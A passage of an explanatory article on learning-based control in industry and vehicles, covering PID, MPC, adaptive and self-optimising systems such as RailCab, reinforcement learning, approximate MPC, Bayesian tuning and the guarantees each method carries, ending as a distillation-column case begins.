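# Learning-based control in industry and vehicles: how it works, what it gains and how it is made safe

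## What is a self-optimising control system?

A control system measures what a machine is doing and sends it commands that keep it close to what its operators want. Control engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is a distillation column, an electric motor or a whole car. The rule that turns measurements into commands is called the controller. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote this rule and tuned it by hand. In learning-based control, some part of the rule comes from data. In a self-optimising system, in the strict sense, the system also changes the goals behind the rule while the machine runs, without an engineer stepping in. Vendors and researchers often apply the term to systems that do much less, so it helps to ask what changes in a particular system and when.

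### Feedback, and three ways to use it

Cruise control shows the basic mechanism. The driver chooses a speed, say 100 km/h, which is the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual speed. An electronic control unit (ECU), one of the small embedded computers that run a vehicle's control software, subtracts the measured speed from the setpoint. The larger the shortfall, the further it opens the throttle. On a hill the car slows, the shortfall grows, the ECU opens the throttle further and the speed recovers. This is called a feedback loop because the sensor measures the effect of each command and the ECU uses that measurement to choose the next one. The designer doesn't need to know in advance where the hills are, because the loop responds to any drop in speed, whether a hill, a headwind or a soft tyre caused it.

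Feedback can also make the car's speed oscillate. An engine takes time to respond, so a controller that corrects too hard keeps accelerating the car after it has regained its speed. The speed overshoots, the throttle closes too far, the speed drops below 100, and the swings can grow. A controlled plant is stable if it stays near its operating point or returns there after a disturbance. Constraints are limits that the plant must stay within at all times, such as a maximum engine speed or the pressure rating of a reactor vessel. A stable loop can still break a constraint before it settles.

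The standard industrial feedback rule is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). Writing $e(t)$ for the error, the setpoint minus the measurement, the command is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term reacts to the present error. On its own, it would leave the car slightly too slow throughout a long climb, because it adds throttle only while there is an error. The integral term removes that gap by growing until the error is gone. The derivative term reduces the command when the error is shrinking fast. An engineer has three gains to tune, and even the cheapest ECU can do the arithmetic. In a chemical plant, the same formula runs in the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system operators use to monitor and run the plant. One DCS may hold hundreds of such loops. The formula doesn't account for constraints, so the integral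 keeps growing even when the throttle is fully open, and engineers have to add separate logic to stop it.

Model predictive control (MPC) puts the constraints into the calculation. It needs a model $f$ that predicts the plant's next state $x_{k+1}$ from its present state and command. At every time step a solver looks for the sequence of $N$ future commands with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\; x_k\in\mathcal X,\; u_k\in\mathcal U.$$

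Here $\ell$ might add up speed error and fuel use, while $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and commands. The controller applies only the first command, then measures again and repeats the calculation, so feedback still corrects for errors in the model. An MPC cruise control with a road map could open the throttle before the hill begins. MPC requires a model and enough computing time. Many process plants change slowly enough that MPC can run on a computer beside the DCS and pass new setpoints to the PID loops every minute or so. An ECU may have only a few milliseconds and little memory, so vehicle engineers tend to simplify the model or compute solutions in advance.

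PID gains and MPC models both become outdated when the plant changes. Once the car is towing a trailer, for example, its old gains are wrong. An adaptive controller re-estimates its parameters from measurements while the plant runs. With the trailer attached, it would compare predicted with measured acceleration, revise its estimate of the car's mass and recompute the gains. Petrol-engine ECUs have long done something similar, correcting the fuel quantity based on the oxygen left in the exhaust, and some DCS loops retune their own PID gains. Adaptation can destabilise a loop if the estimates are wrong. Even when it works, it does not change the designer's definition of good control.

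### The Paderborn definition

Collaborative Research Centre 614 at the University of Paderborn, funded by the German Research Foundation, gave the term "self-optimisation" a precise meaning during its years of work on self-optimising mechanical systems. In *The Paradigm of Self-optimization*, Dellnitz, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2014) define it as the ability of a technical system "to endogenously adapt its objective regarding changing influences" and to adapt its behaviour to match. "Endogenously" means that the system makes the change itself, without an operator or engineer. They accept that adaptive control copes with plants whose parameters are unknown or drifting, but they still regard it as a compromise for situations the designer anticipated.

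External objectives, such as maximum comfort, are set by a user or another machine, while inherent objectives, such as energy efficiency, come from the system's design purpose. The ones the system pursues at a given moment are its internal objectives, and self-optimisation changes these.

A self-optimising control system repeats three actions as conditions change. First, it analyses its situation, which covers its own state, its surroundings, messages from other systems, stored observations and how well it is meeting its current objectives. Then it determines its objectives by selecting from a fixed list, changing the relative weights of existing objectives or, most ambitiously, generating new ones. Finally, it adapts its behaviour by changing either parameters, such as a controller gain, or its structure, for instance by swapping one controller for another. If a mechanical part breaks, safety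 should become the top objective, and the machine should change how it drives accordingly.

A little notation makes the difference from adaptive control plain. Let $\theta$ be the controller's parameters, $z$ the current conditions, $f_1,\dots,f_k$ the objectives (each a quantity to keep small) and $w_1,\dots,w_k$ their weights. Good control then means something like

$$\theta^*(z,w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^k w_i\, f_i(\theta; z).$$

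A fixed controller keeps both $\theta$ and $w$ constant. An adaptive controller changes $\theta$ as $z$ changes but keeps $w$ constant. A self-optimising system changes $w$, and $\theta$ changes as a result. The weighted sum is a simplification, since the Paderborn engineers mostly worked with the full range of possible compromises between objectives, but it correctly shows that a self-optimising system changes the priorities among its objectives.

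### RailCab

The centre tried its ideas on RailCab, a railway of small driverless vehicles that run on demand instead of to a timetable. To save energy, the vehicles close up into convoys without mechanical couplings. The system was built at a scale of 1:2.5. *Examples of Self-optimizing Systems* (Böcker, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2014) describes a 530-metre test track, which the university built in 2003, and two 1.2-tonne test vehicles that could reach 10 m/s on it.

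The vehicle's energy store is the clearest case of what self-optimisation adds. A linear motor, with one half in the track and the other in the vehicle, both propels RailCab and passes electrical power to it. That power does not suffice under all conditions, so each vehicle also carries a battery for endurance and a bank of double-layer capacitors for short bursts. Some rule has to split the load between them, and the designers wanted two things from it. The first was low energy loss over a stretch of track lasting a time $T$:

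$$f_1 = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T} p_{\text{loss}}\,dt.$$

The second was a reserve against unexpected peaks, which they expressed as keeping the capacitors' state of charge $s$ near a middle value:

$$f_2 = \frac{1}{T}\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T}\left(\frac{s - s_{\text{med}}}{s_{\max}-s_{\text{med}}}\right)^2 dt.$$

A half-charged capacitor can deliver or absorb an unexpected burst of power. Keeping it half-charged uses energy, so no single split minimises both the losses and the reserve measure. The best compromises form the Pareto set. A setting belongs to this set if no other setting is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Across the Pareto set for RailCab's energy store, losses could fall by 23% and the reserve measure by 98%, but not both at once.

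A conventional designer picks one point in that set and builds it in. An adaptive controller keeps the same weighting as the surroundings change. A self-optimising controller moves between points in the set, using rules of thumb to prioritise low losses when energy on board is short, power from the track is expensive and the forecast of power demand is reliable, and to prioritise the reserve otherwise.

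Böcker and colleagues compared this system with a fixed weighting on two runs over the same section at the same speed. On the first run, the forecast was poor, so the system gave priority to the reserve and ignored losses. It scored up to 82% better on the reserve objective than the fixed strategy. On the second run, the forecast was good, so the system gave priority to reducing losses, and average power dissipation was 13% lower than with the fixed strategy. Conventional and adaptive controllers both use a fixed weighting, so the comparison is a relevant test of self-optimisation. However, the figures come from the system's builders, and each run is scored on the objective the system prioritised for that run. The value of switching therefore depends on whether one agrees with the rules that set the priorities.

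RailCab's active suspension uses feedback to control the weighting between comfort and power use, much as cruise control uses it to control speed. An inner loop damps the motion of the vehicle body, using three adjustable damping parameters. A slower outer loop measures the current balance between comfort and power use, compares it with the desired balance, and picks new damping parameters from the Pareto set to close the gap. On a test rig that simulated unpredictable track disturbances, the outer loop ran once every 3.5 seconds, because the objective values took that long to settle, and it reached a new balance within one or two cycles.

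Learning plays only a small part. Dellnitz and colleagues allow for learning methods, but computing a whole Pareto set takes a lot of computation, so engineers usually do it in advance and store the results. A RailCab could change its own priorities in service, but much of the time it would only be selecting among these stored results. For the energy store, a cruder search runs on board when a stretch of track is unfamiliar.

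### The Operator-Controller-Module

An optimiser may need seconds or minutes, while a motor or a steering actuator needs its next command at once. The Paderborn answer is a software architecture with three levels, the Operator-Controller-Module. As Gausemeier and Kahl, in *Architecture and Design Methodology of Self-Optimizing Mechatronic Systems*, describe it, the levels divide the work as follows:

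- The controller is an ordinary feedback loop and the only level with direct access to the actuators. It runs in hard real time, which means that a late answer counts as a failure. It can hold several configurations and switch between them.
- The reflective operator supervises the controller. It cannot command an actuator, but it can change the controller's parameters or switch its configuration. It too runs in hard real time, and it filters whatever comes down from above.
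- The cognitive operator is where learning and optimisation happen. It works in soft real time or slower. A late result is less useful, but the loop below carries on without it.

*Towards the Design of Cognitive Functions in Self-Optimizing Systems* (Dumitrescu, Gausemeier and Romaus, 2009) applies the scheme to the energy store. Current and voltage loops are at the bottom. The middle level holds the monitoring functions and a database of emergency strategies in case both optimisers fail. The two optimisers and the stored Pareto sets are at the top. RailCab's steering has a similar fallback, which aims the wheels at the middle of the clearance between flange and rail if the optimiser produces no path. The division between levels can vary. When the change of objectives must itself meet a hard deadline, Gausemeier and Kahl move all three actions of self-optimisation into the reflective operator,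 which limits how elaborate those actions can be.

The word "cognitive" means less here than it might suggest. The Paderborn group borrowed the layered structure from cognitive science, along with terms for functions such as observing, recognising, memorising and solving problems. Dumitrescu and colleagues sorted these functions under the three actions and said that realising them requires at least a knowledge base. In the energy store, this amounts to a database and two optimisation programs.

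### Aachen's cognitive control unit

A research cluster in Aachen on production in high-wage countries applied the Paderborn idea to factories. Its architecture arranges controllers in a hierarchy, from process to machine, cell and production segment. Each level above the process may adjust its own objectives, such as wear at a machine or throughput at a cell, as long as they do not contradict those set from above.

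The "cognitive control unit" is a cell-level controller for robotic assembly. Parts arrive on a conveyor in random order, including some that the current product does not need. An operator supplies only the geometry of the finished product, including the position and orientation of every part, and the unit determines the next assembly step. It uses Soar, a software architecture that simulates human cognition by applying if-then rules.

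The rules look only one step ahead, which is not far enough to avoid trouble later in the sequence, so the Aachen researchers added a planner. It takes the finished product apart in software, lists every valid order of assembly as a graph, and assigns a weight to each step. For instance, a two-finger gripper needs two free parallel faces. If a part has none, a person must place it, and the planner gives that step a high weight to discourage it. In simulations with products made of cubes, the planner reduced the number of manual steps for every product size that needed any, and the reduction was statistically significant for 12-part products ($p<0.01$).

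In Aachen, "cognitive" thus meant symbolic reasoning in the style of a person, using rules that production experts wrote by hand. Most people now expect the word to mean nearly the opposite. Nothing in the unit was fitted to data. The researchers saw that as an advantage because a worker beside the robot could follow what it was doing, and no parameters had to be re-estimated when the order of parts on the belt changed.

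The same cluster also called quite different machines "self-optimising". In injection moulding, its engineers used the known relation between a plastic's pressure, volume and temperature to calculate the right pressure in the mould, and had an MPC controller follow it. In a test where they switched off the mould's cooling after 15 cycles, part weight drifted far less than under conventional control. The target, the same specific volume in every cycle, never changed, so by the Paderborn definition this is good model-based control, not self-optimisation. A milling system from the cluster plans its own test cuts, fits formulas to the measurements and proposes the best one, which an expert then checks. This system does learn from data, but only before production starts.

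### From fixed to self-changing

These cases fall into five levels, based on where the control rule comes from and what can still change once the machine is in service. Cruise control is again the example.

| Rung | Where the control rule comes from | What changes in service | Cruise control on this rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed controller | An engineer chooses the structure and the gains | Nothing | PID with factory gains |
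| 2. Controller tuned by learning | An algorithm picks the gains of a conventional controller from data | Nothing until the next tuning | PID with gains from automated test drives |
| 3. Learned and frozen controller | The rule, or the model inside it, comes from data | Nothing until engineers replace it | A neural network that engineers train on recorded drives and then lock |
| 4. Online learning | As on the lower rungs, as a starting point | Parameters of the controller or its model | A controller that goes on adjusting to each trailer and each set of tyres |
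| 5. System that changes its own objectives | As on the lower rungs, as a starting point | The objectives or their weights, and then the behaviour | A car that shifts from holding speed to saving fuel when the tank runs low |

Classical adaptive control is the oldest method on the fourth rung. The first and third rungs are less distinct than they appear in the table, since engineers have long fitted the models inside industrial MPC to measurements from the plant. For anyone who has to test a controller, the biggest difference is between the third rung and the fourth. Engineers can examine the exact controller that will run on any of the first three rungs, but from the fourth on, the controller in service a year later may differ from the one they examined.

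A machine on a higher rung is not necessarily cleverer. RailCab's energy store reached the fifth rung with hand-written rules and stored solutions, while a frozen neural network on the third can be much harder to analyse. A system can also skip rungs, since objectives can change in a machine that never learns.

Products sold as self-optimising may be at any of these levels. They can include a PID loop with an automatic tuning button or a network that has not changed since it left the supplier. To tell which level a product is at, a buyer has to find out whether anything in the controller changes after commissioning and, if so, whether the objectives change or only the parameters.

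## How does a controller learn from data?

Engineers can use data to correct a model of the plant, set the gains of a PID loop, or set every parameter of a neural network that replaces the loop. These methods come from different research traditions but start from the same mathematical problem. They differ mainly in how much of that problem an engineer has to specify.

### The control problem

Take the cooling plant of a hall full of computers. Its state $x_k$ at time step $k$ lists the temperatures of the air and the chilled water. The command $u_k$ sets the fans and pumps. The disturbance $w_k$ stands for everything the operator cannot choose, such as the weather and the heat from the computers. A function $f$, the plant's dynamics, gives the next state:

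$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

The controller, or policy, is a function $\pi$ of the state, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. The engineer wants the policy with the lowest cost $J$ that also respects the constraints:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0 \text{ at every step } k.$$

Here $J$ might be the expected electricity use over a year, and $g = T - 27$ would keep the air temperature $T$ at or below 27 °C. MPC solves a version of this problem only for the plant's current state, using an existing model of $f$.

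In practice that model may be poor or missing. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, that the dynamics, the cost function and the constraints may each be partly or wholly unknown. The missing information has to come from measurements, typically a log of states, the commands given in those states, and the states one step later. Many plants do not measure the full state, so the controller must estimate it or work from the sensor readings it has.

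The tutorial deals mostly with offline learning, which ends before the controller goes into service. We also assume offline learning here, except where a method keeps learning on the plant.

### Learning a model of the plant

The most conservative use of data keeps MPC and improves its model. Engineers usually know some of the physics, so they split the model into a nominal part $\hat f_n$, which they write down, and a correction $\hat f_l$, which they learn:

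$$\hat f(x,u) = \hat f_n(x,u) + \hat f_l(x,u).$$

The learning algorithm fits a correction only to the errors of the nominal model, $x_{k+1} - \hat f_n(x_k,u_k)$. If the physics is unknown, $\hat f_n$ is zero and the correction has to predict the entire next state.

Least squares is the simplest way to fit the correction. Suppose the nominal model of the cooling plant ignores the heat that the fan motors give off. At fan settings 1, 2 and 3 the air turns out to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 °C warmer than predicted. If the correction has the form $\theta \times \text{setting}$, the best $\theta$ is

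$$\theta = \frac{1(0.2) + 2(0.4) + 3(0.5)}{1^2+2^2+3^2} = \frac{2.5}{14} \approx 0.18.$$

The model now adds 0.18 °C per fan setting. The same calculation works with many variables at once. It also works with curved functions of the state, as long as the engineer chooses the functions and only their coefficients are left to calculate.

The log must contain enough variety. If the old controller always raised the fan speed in exact proportion to the temperature, no formula could separate the effect of the fans from the effect of the heat, and more data of the same kind would not help. Schoellig and colleagues note that even for a linear plant, the amount of data needed can be exponential in the worst cases. Least squares does provide bounds on the error of its coefficients, so MPC can treat that error as one more disturbance of limited size and leave a margin for it.

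When the engineer cannot name suitable functions, a neural network can represent the correction. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error between the predicted and recorded next states. This is much more flexible, but the network does not by itself provide an estimate of how large its error may be. One remedy is to bound how sensitive its output is to its input. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For networks with common activation functions, the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices is an upper bound on $L$. Three layers with norm 2 each give a bound of 8, and three with norm 0.9 each give about 0.73. Some training methods rescale the weights to keep this bound small, and a stability analysis can then use it.

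A Gaussian process produces an error estimate along with each prediction. The engineer picks a kernel $\kappa(z,z')$, a formula for how strongly the model's error at one combination of state and command $z$ should resemble its error at another, $z'$. Let $\Gamma$ be the recorded errors, $K$ the kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, $K_z$ the kernel values between the recorded points and a new point $z$, and $\Sigma$ the measurement noise. The predicted error at $z$ and its variance are then

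$$\hat\mu = K_z^\top (K+\Sigma)^{-1}\Gamma, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \kappa(z,z) - K_z^\top (K+\Sigma)^{-1}K_z.$$

Suppose the model has a single recorded point with an error of 0.5, the kernel equals 1 for identical points, and the noise variance is 0.1. At that point, the predicted correction is $0.5/1.1 \approx 0.45$, and the variance falls from 1 to $1 - 1/1.1 \approx 0.09$. Far away, the kernel is close to zero, so the predicted correction is also close to zero and the variance is close to 1. Where there is no data, the model therefore falls back on the physics, and the high variance indicates that its prediction is uncertain.

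That uncertainty estimate is only as good as the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues show this with a car that has noisy measurements of the height of bumpy ground everywhere except on one stretch. A regression that uses the right periodic functions predicts the missing stretch correctly. A Gaussian process without that knowledge, but with kernel settings tuned to the data, gives an appropriately wide band of uncertainty there. But with the wrong functions or kernel settings, both methods can be biased and overconfident at the same time. Gaussian processes also need a lot of computation, and doubling the data makes fitting take about eight times as much work.

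In the same example, the car then uses the learned terrain in an MPC controller. It has to reach a target without exceeding a speed of 0.6, and the controller tightens this limit in proportion to the predicted uncertainty $\sigma$ of the speed $v$:

$$|v| + \beta\sigma \le 0.6.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 2, the planned speed has to stay below 0.5. With $\beta = 0$, the car broke the speed limit. With $\beta = 2$, the researchers observed no violations, but the cost rose because the car drove more cautiously. When they added measurements from the missing stretch, the cost at $\beta = 2$ came back down, still without violations.

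*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) obtains a fairly strong guarantee with this approach. The method identifies the dynamics from a log, then trains two networks together. One is the controller and the other is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that the plant returns to its operating point. A solver then searches for any state that would break the proof. The guarantee depends on knowing in advance a list of functions that contains the true dynamics, on having data rich enough to determine their coefficients, and on staying inside a bounded region. The evidence so far consists of numerical examples.

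A controller can also predict directly from recorded data, without a model. If the plant is linear and the measurements are noise-free, every possible trajectory is a combination of stretches of one recorded trajectory, provided the recorded commands were varied enough. An MPC controller can therefore search among combinations of these stretches. On flat ground, the car in the tutorial needs at least 51 recorded samples to drive exactly as it would with a perfect model, and more data brings no improvement. Below a much smaller number of samples, the control problem has no solution. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, which violate the assumptions, the controller needs more data, and some error remains however much it gets.

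### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need a model at all, at least in its basic form. The algorithm tries commands, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Its aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. For the cooling plant, the reward could be minus the power drawn. The reward is the engineer's only statement of what the controller is for. An RL controller rewarded only for saving power would do best to switch the cooling off, so the reward also needs a penalty for heat.

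Commands are hard to judge because their consequences arrive late. Turning the fans down saves power now, but it may make the chillers work harder an hour later. RL handles this with a value function, $Q(x,u)$, which estimates the total discounted reward from giving command $u$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. A controller with a correct $Q$ would only have to pick the command with the highest value in its present state.

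Q-learning builds this function from single steps. After command $u$ in state $x$ has produced reward $r$ and next state $x'$, it updates one entry in a table:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u)\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry for "fans at half speed" in the present state is −10. The plant draws 8 kW during the step, so the reward is −8. The best value in the next state is −9, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The new estimate of the total is $-8 + 0.9 \times (-9) = -16.1$, which is 6.1 worse than the table had it. The entry moves a tenth of the way:

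$$-10 + 0.1 \times (-16.1 + 10) = -10.61.$$

The command now looks slightly worse than before. No one had to tell the algorithm how the plant works.

The same numbers show why RL needs so much data. If the plant stayed in one state and drew 8 kW forever, the true value would be $-8/(1-0.9) = -80$. Starting from −10 and learning at this rate, the entry would need more than 400 updates to come within 1 of that value, and that is for a single state with a single command. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum, and states that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, given enough exploration and a suitable schedule of step sizes.

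"Enough exploration" means the algorithm must keep trying commands that look bad. A common rule picks the command that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. On a chemical reactor, a random command may ruin a batch or cause more serious harm.

A table also becomes useless when the state includes a dozen temperatures that can each take any value. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each possible command. It stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too alike. It computes its training targets with an older copy of the network so that they don't shift at every update. DQN can still only choose from a finite list of commands. Bloor and colleagues report that Hwangbo and Sin divided the continuous range of settings for an extraction column in drug manufacturing into 35 options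 so that they could use DQN.

Valves and motors take continuous commands, so process engineers more often use methods that adjust the policy directly. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a policy network that outputs a probability distribution over commands, and let $G_k$ be the discounted reward collected from step $k$ onwards. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_k\mid x_k)\; G_k\right],$$

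where $J$ is now a reward to increase. Each update makes commands that preceded high rewards more likely. The plant's dynamics do not appear in the formula, because the policy's weights have no influence on them. That is what makes the method model-free. The trouble is noise. A good command followed by bad luck gets the blame for the bad luck.

Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by training two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values, much as in Q-learning. The actor learns from the critic's estimate of how much better a command is than the policy's average in that state, so it does not favour a command just because the state was already good. Bloor and colleagues find that these methods dominate recent process-control work, with studies on tank systems, a distillation column and polymerisation reactors.

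### Where the trials take place

Few plant owners would let an untrained network experiment on their equipment, so training usually takes place in a simulator. This means RL still needs a model, which it was meant to avoid, but the simulator can be any program that produces a next state, even one too slow or complicated for MPC to optimise. The policy then has to work on a real plant that differs from the simulated one. Engineers often vary the simulator's parameters, such as friction or heat transfer, during training so that the policy cannot rely on any single value. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this robustness reduces performance, and that it is hard to tell in advance by how much.

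A second stage of training on the real plant can recover some of it. Petsagkourakis and colleagues, whose work Bloor and colleagues review, first trained a policy for bioreactors on an approximate model and then let it adapt from batch to batch, so the controller was no longer frozen in the second stage. The policy outperformed a nonlinear MPC controller in three case studies and needed much less computation while running.

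A controller can also learn a model from its trials and use it to simulate more. In Dyna, the classic example of this approach, each real step updates both the value function and the model, and the model then generates additional simulated steps to learn from. Model-based RL typically needs fewer real trials than model-free RL. Some versions use the learned model to search ahead before every command, and these differ from MPC with a learned model mainly in terminology.

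Offline RL learns from a fixed log without trying new actions, which suits a plant that has ten years of operating records but cannot allow experiments. Its weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the controller meets in service. If the operators never ran the fans slowly on a hot afternoon, the log doesn't show what happens when they do. The critic may still mistakenly give that combination a high value, and the new policy will then choose it. In ordinary RL, the next trial would expose the mistake.

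Schoellig and colleagues illustrate RL on the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves along a track to swing up and balance a pole hinged on top of it. A DQN agent can push left, push right or do nothing. Its reward is the product of three factors, which are highest when the pole is upright, the cart is in the middle of the track and the pole is turning slowly. After training, the agent swings the pole up quickly and balances it. During training, its performance fluctuates a lot and sometimes gets worse, partly because the agent tries random commands, so an engineer who stopped at an arbitrary moment could get a bad controller even if training was going well overall.

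### Copying a slow controller

Sometimes a good controller already exists and is simply too slow. An MPC controller with a detailed nonlinear model may need seconds per command, which an ECU does not have. Engineers can run it offline on many thousands of states, record the command it chooses in each, and train a neural network to reproduce the pairs:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \left\| \pi_\theta(x_i) - u^{\text{MPC}}(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

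This is imitation learning with a machine as the expert, and control engineers call the result approximate MPC. It is the most conventional kind of learning in this section because every example comes with the right answer, so it needs no reward design or trial and error. Engineers can also generate as much data as their computing time allows.

Replacing the solver with a network makes the controller faster and, just as importantly, makes its running time predictable. A solver may take ten iterations in one state and a hundred in the next, while a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output always does 2,750 multiplications. For an embedded computer with a hard deadline, a constant running time can matter more than a short average one.

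The network also inherits the MPC controller's flaws, including any error in its model, and adds its own. MPC respects the constraints because its solver checks them, but the network only approximates the solver's answers, so a small error near a limit may break it. Engineers can design the original MPC controller to tolerate command errors up to a certain size, then show that the network's errors stay below it. They can also project each of the network's commands back onto the permitted set. Changing the limits or the objective can also require new data and retraining, although researchers are working on networks that accept such changes as inputs.

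Schoellig and colleagues find a lot of theory but only a few applications on real hardware. They list power electronics, several robots and production-grade automotive electronic control units (ECUs).

### Tuning a few gains

Bayesian optimisation keeps the controller's structure fixed and learns only its settings. Let $\theta$ now be a few numbers, such as the three gains of a PID loop, and let $J(\theta)$ be the cost measured in one test run with those settings. There is no known formula for $J$, so the only way to find its value at some $\theta$ is to run the plant, and each run takes time.

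The method fits a Gaussian process to the runs so far, with the gains as input and the cost as output. This gives a predicted cost and an uncertainty for every setting not yet tried. A second formula, the acquisition function, uses both to choose the next run. One popular choice is the expected improvement over the lowest cost so far, $J_{\text{best}}$:

$$\text{EI}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(J_{\text{best}} - J(\theta),\, 0\right)\right].$$

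Suppose the best cost so far is 10. One candidate has a predicted cost of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its expected improvement is about 0.5. Another has a predicted cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so its expected improvement is about 0.8. The algorithm tries the second candidate first because it could turn out to be much better than 10, and only one run is lost if it doesn't.

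Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, use the cart-pole as their teaching example, and Schoellig and colleagues, who share two authors with them, adapt it. The task is easier than the one the DQN agent faced. The pole starts near upright, and the cart has to follow jumps in its target position without dropping it. A simple feedback law with four gains can do this. Three of them stay fixed, and the algorithm tunes the fourth between −10 and −2. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the cost adds up tracking errors and control effort:

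$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(10\,\lVert e_k(\theta)\rVert_1 + |u_k(\theta)|\right).$$

After five iterations, the algorithm has found a near-optimal gain. That is two and a half minutes of data.

Bayesian optimisation adds little when there is only one gain to tune, because trying 20 evenly spaced values would take ten minutes and need no statistics. It becomes more useful with more gains. Trying every combination of 20 values for each of the four gains would take 160,000 runs, or about eight weeks without a break. The method works well for a modest number of parameters, and controller tuning involves anything from a few to several tens. In this form, it cannot tune a neural network with thousands of weights.

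The approach has spread well beyond teaching examples. Stenger and colleagues review 110 papers that tuned controllers on physical hardware, starting with a walking robot in 2007. The method is attractive partly because the engineer doesn't need to know the control law. It is enough to be able to change some of the controller's settings and measure the result, so the method works even on a supplier's proprietary controller. Stenger and colleagues also criticize the field's lack of standard benchmark problems, which makes it hard to say which of the many variants is best.

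Any guarantee comes from the controller structure that the engineer left unchanged. If a type of controller is provably stable for all gains in some range, tuning within that range cannot make it unstable. Outside such a range, a single unlucky trial can destabilise the plant, so some variants try only settings predicted to be safe.

These methods overlap. Bloor and colleagues built a PID structure into an RL policy network, so that the network already resembles a controller when it starts learning. They also describe work by McClement and colleagues, who trained an RL agent on many simulated processes until it could quickly tune the controller of a process it had not seen.

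### What each method can guarantee

Schoellig and colleagues set the families side by side, and the table below condenses their comparison.

| Method | What it learns | Data it needs | Guarantee it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares model | Coefficients of a linear model or of chosen functions | Recorded states and commands | Stability and constraints, within the error bounds |
| Neural-network model | The weights of a network that predicts the next state | Recorded states and commands | Stability, if the network's sensitivity has a known bound |
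| Gaussian-process model | A probability distribution over possible dynamics | Recorded states and commands | Constraints with a chosen probability; stability under further assumptions |
| Prediction directly from recordings | No separate model | Recordings with sufficiently varied commands | Stability and constraints |
| Model-free RL | A policy, a value function or both | Very many trials, or a fixed log | None intrinsic |
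| Model-based RL | A model as well as a policy or value function | Usually fewer trials | Safety through added tools, such as safety filters |
| Approximate MPC | A policy | Commands computed by the original MPC | Constraints, if margins or projection absorb the network's errors |
| Bayesian optimisation | A few controller settings | A few runs on the plant | Whatever the controller's structure provides |

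Each guarantee in the last column holds only if its assumptions about the plant are true. A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel, for example, still outputs a probability, but an incorrect one. A buyer would have to check the assumptions for the plant in question.

"None intrinsic" for model-free RL means that nothing in the algorithm bounds what the trained policy will do. The algorithm has no model, so there is no model error to measure and derive a margin from. Even a million flawless simulated trials don't guarantee how the policy will behave outside them. Bloor and colleagues, who are much more interested in promoting RL than control theorists are, make nearly the same point about the process industry. They note that closed-loop stability and the ability to hold a setpoint without a lasting error are both critical in chemical plants, and that standard RL formulations do not inherently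 address either.

Enforcing limits is a related problem. A common way to do this in RL is to cap the expected total of violations, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. A pressure vessel, for example, has to survive every run, and a low average over many runs does not rule out a severe violation in one of them.

A component outside the policy can provide the missing guarantee. Schoellig and colleagues repeated their DQN experiment with the cart required to stay between positions −1 and 2.4, and added a safety filter. The filter passes the agent's command if it is certified safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. With the filter active throughout training, the agent stayed within the limits and reached high rewards after fewer interactions than the unfiltered agent. The comparison is not quite even, because the filter judges each command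 by using a model of the cart to predict its position one step later, and the unfiltered agent had no such model.

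## What have learned controllers achieved in industrial plants?

An RL controller has been moving two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022, even though standard RL doesn't guarantee how a trained policy will behave and few chemical plants can tolerate unexpected behaviour. Companies have described this case in more detail than most, but nearly all the evidence comes from the firm that runs the column and the firm that sells the controller. The savings from learned controllers that cool buildings and data centres are often smaller, but some of the trials are much better designed.

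### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from raw materials that include butadiene. The plant purifies butadiene by heating a mixture of hydrocarbons in a tall column, where the components that evaporate more easily rise and the others sink. Some impurities boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so the column needs a steady liquid level and well-controlled heating. Part of the heat is waste heat and the rest comes from steam, which costs money. The operators tried to hold the level constant while using as much waste heat as possible.

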